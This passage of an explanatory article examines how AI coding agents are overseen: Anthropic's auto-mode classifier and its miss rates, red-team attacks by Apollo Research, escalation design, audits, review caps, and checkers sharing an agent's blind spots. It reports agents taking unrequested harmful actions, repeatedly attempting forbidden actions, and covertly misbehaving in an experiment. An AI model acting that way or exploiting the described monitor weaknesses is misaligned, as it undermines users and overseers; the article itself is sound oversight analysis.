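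The announcement also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

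In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, including 50 dangerous commands, quick human review took 28 hours and caught seven of the 50. A classifier with the March error rates would catch 41 or 42 and raise about 40 false alarms. Anthropic still doesn't regard the classifier as a replacement for careful review of important infrastructure, and advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

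### The work of running a checker

False alarms take little human time in auto mode because the agent handles most of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in a person. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take around 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 blocks from false alarms alone, so when the system calls in a person, it is often because the agent keeps trying to do something the policy forbids.

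Answering such a call can take longer than answering a permission prompt, since the person has to work out what led up to it. Jarmak suggests that every escalation should include a one-line question, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide. It also has to name somebody with the power to stop the work, because otherwise it is only a notification, which people learn to ignore.

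The policy also needs upkeep. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A team that tested only the new cases after a change would overlook attacks that the classifier used to catch and now misses.

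Standing rules can also go wrong in more mundane ways. One of Jarmak's review files contained 35 rules while its heading still said 29. More seriously, Jarmak had built an approval queue to hold certain decisions for a person, and an audit found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. A person reading the policy would have believed that nothing could run without approval. Finding this kind of fault requires disabling a component in a test environment and checking whether the action stops.

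Auditing the checker's judgment is a separate job. Jarmak recommends that people review flagged cases to estimate the false alarms and sample unflagged ones to estimate the misses. Misses are harder to estimate because they are rare. In the example, the classifier would let through eight or nine dangerous commands among nearly 10,000 permitted actions, so a random sample of 300 would have less than a one-in-four chance of including any.

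Auditors are more likely to find failures if they sample more heavily where they expect them, such as in sessions with vague instructions. They can then weight the results to reflect normal use. They can also plant known dangerous cases in a test copy, as they can when testing human reviewers. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, but blocks, like rejections by people, are a poor measure of how many errors were caught.

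### Sending people the risky cases

A team that can't review everything can choose what people review. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. If the developers' labels are right, every user gets fewer approval requests.

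Jarmak extends this into a general order of work. Exact rules handle whatever a program can settle, such as whether an agent wrote outside its permitted folder. A language model handles questions that need context, and people review the remaining cases. The evidence for this order is one practitioner's account. The evidence for sending people selected cases is better. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues that Jarmak cites, doing so increased detection by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything, at a 1% false alarm rate. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving covertly, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary mistakes.

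Even a small false alarm rate can use up the hours that automated checks save. If an agent takes a million harmless actions and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them for human review, people have to review 10,000 cases. At five minutes each, that takes about 833 hours.

### Capping the flow into review

Some institutions can't control how much work they receive. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submissions easier to write. The load on reviewers is *V* × *L*, where *V* is the number of submissions and *L* is the reviewer hours each one needs. Review stays thorough only while this load doesn't exceed the reviewers' capacity, *C*.

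If the load grows by a share *g* every year while capacity stays fixed, and capacity starts at *s* times the load, the time until overload is

*t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*)

For an institution with twice the capacity it needs and a load growing at 30% a year, this gives the following times:

| Change | Years until overload |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 5.3 |
| Four times as many reviewers | 7.9 |
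| Growth cut to 15% | 5.0 |
| Growth cut to 7.5% | 9.6 |
| No growth | never |

Each doubling of the staff adds another 2.6 years, while each halving of the growth rate roughly doubles the time. Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters review. The institution would cap its reviewers' total hours below the point where their error rate starts to rise, and occasionally plant errors to check that the cap is low enough. Work that exceeds the cap would wait for the next period.

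A program also scores each submission on things it can count, such as pages, references or patent claims. It divides each count by the usual number for the field, ignores results below 1 and multiplies the rest. A submission with twice the usual length, references and claims scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Above some threshold, the submitter has to make up for the extra load with their own time. In Naito's illustration, they wait at an office that verifies their identity, for two hours if the score is at the threshold and 16 hours if it is eight times the threshold. A fee wouldn't have the same effect, because a rich submitter could pay it any number of times.

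Naito doesn't recommend the waiting room as it stands, because it would be hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. Simpler limits already exist. For example, Naito notes that arXiv, the online archive of scientific papers, has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 2026.

The benefits are uncertain. In simulations with assumed values, adding only reviewers led to overload after a median of five years, and adding a submission limit and the score delayed it to eight years. If submitters learn to get around the score within about six years, most of the simulations show no gain over hiring reviewers. Naito thinks they may learn in one or two years, in which case the protection would come from the limit and the cap. Nobody has calibrated the model with data from a real institution.

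A company that runs its own agents needs such a scheme less, because it can give them less work. The cap on hours may still be useful, though. If a reviewer has 50 hours a week for plans that take three minutes each, any plan after the first 1,000 waits until the next week. Managers can see that queue grow, but they might not notice reviewers reading each plan a little faster. The customer support company whose code changes tripled instead let the share of changes reviewed by humans fall.

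### When the checker makes the same mistake

An automated checker is often a language model similar to the one it checks, so the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 of 100,000 placebo answers wrong and a checker catches 83% of the errors, leaving 170. If 200 of the errors come from trials with sham surgery, which neither model recognizes as a placebo, the checker misses all 200 and catches 83% of the other 800. That leaves 336 errors, almost twice as many, and most of them are wrong in the same direction.

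Naito also argues that a person responsible for a result can't rely on a checker that nobody has checked, and that using another model to check it only postpones the problem until it reaches a person. This is right, but that person can test the checker on a sample instead of repeating all the work. Sampling is a weaker reply in the fields Naito has in mind, where one missed error can do severe harm.

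Designers can remove one source of shared mistakes by giving the checker different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. Withholding the explanations stops them from passing the agent's errors to the classifier, but it doesn't fix gaps in knowledge that both models have from training.

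A separate model that did not do the work can also check it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In four of them, a separate model tested the result and returned its findings for repair. These four raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the usual computing cost. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they raised it by 3.9 to 6.6 points at almost no extra cost. Asking the agent to recheck its own finished work raised average accuracy by at most about six points on either benchmark, and some versions cost considerably more.

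Qwen3.7-Plus did the separate checking for all seven models, which allows a rough test of whether a checker helps models from its own family less. Averaged over the four designs, the two Qwen models gained about 13 points on Terminal-Bench and the other five about 6. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen models gained less than 3 points and the others between 6 and 7. The pattern reverses between benchmarks, so belonging to the checker's family doesn't explain the gains in any simple way. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the final work was correct, which is indirect evidence about whether the checker and the model it checks make the same mistakes.

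People are not automatically an independent second check either. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 of the planted commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding one of these testers after the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A check on something outside both models would probably add more, such as an exact rule about which folders an agent may write to, or an auditor who reads in the surgical paper how the control group was treated.
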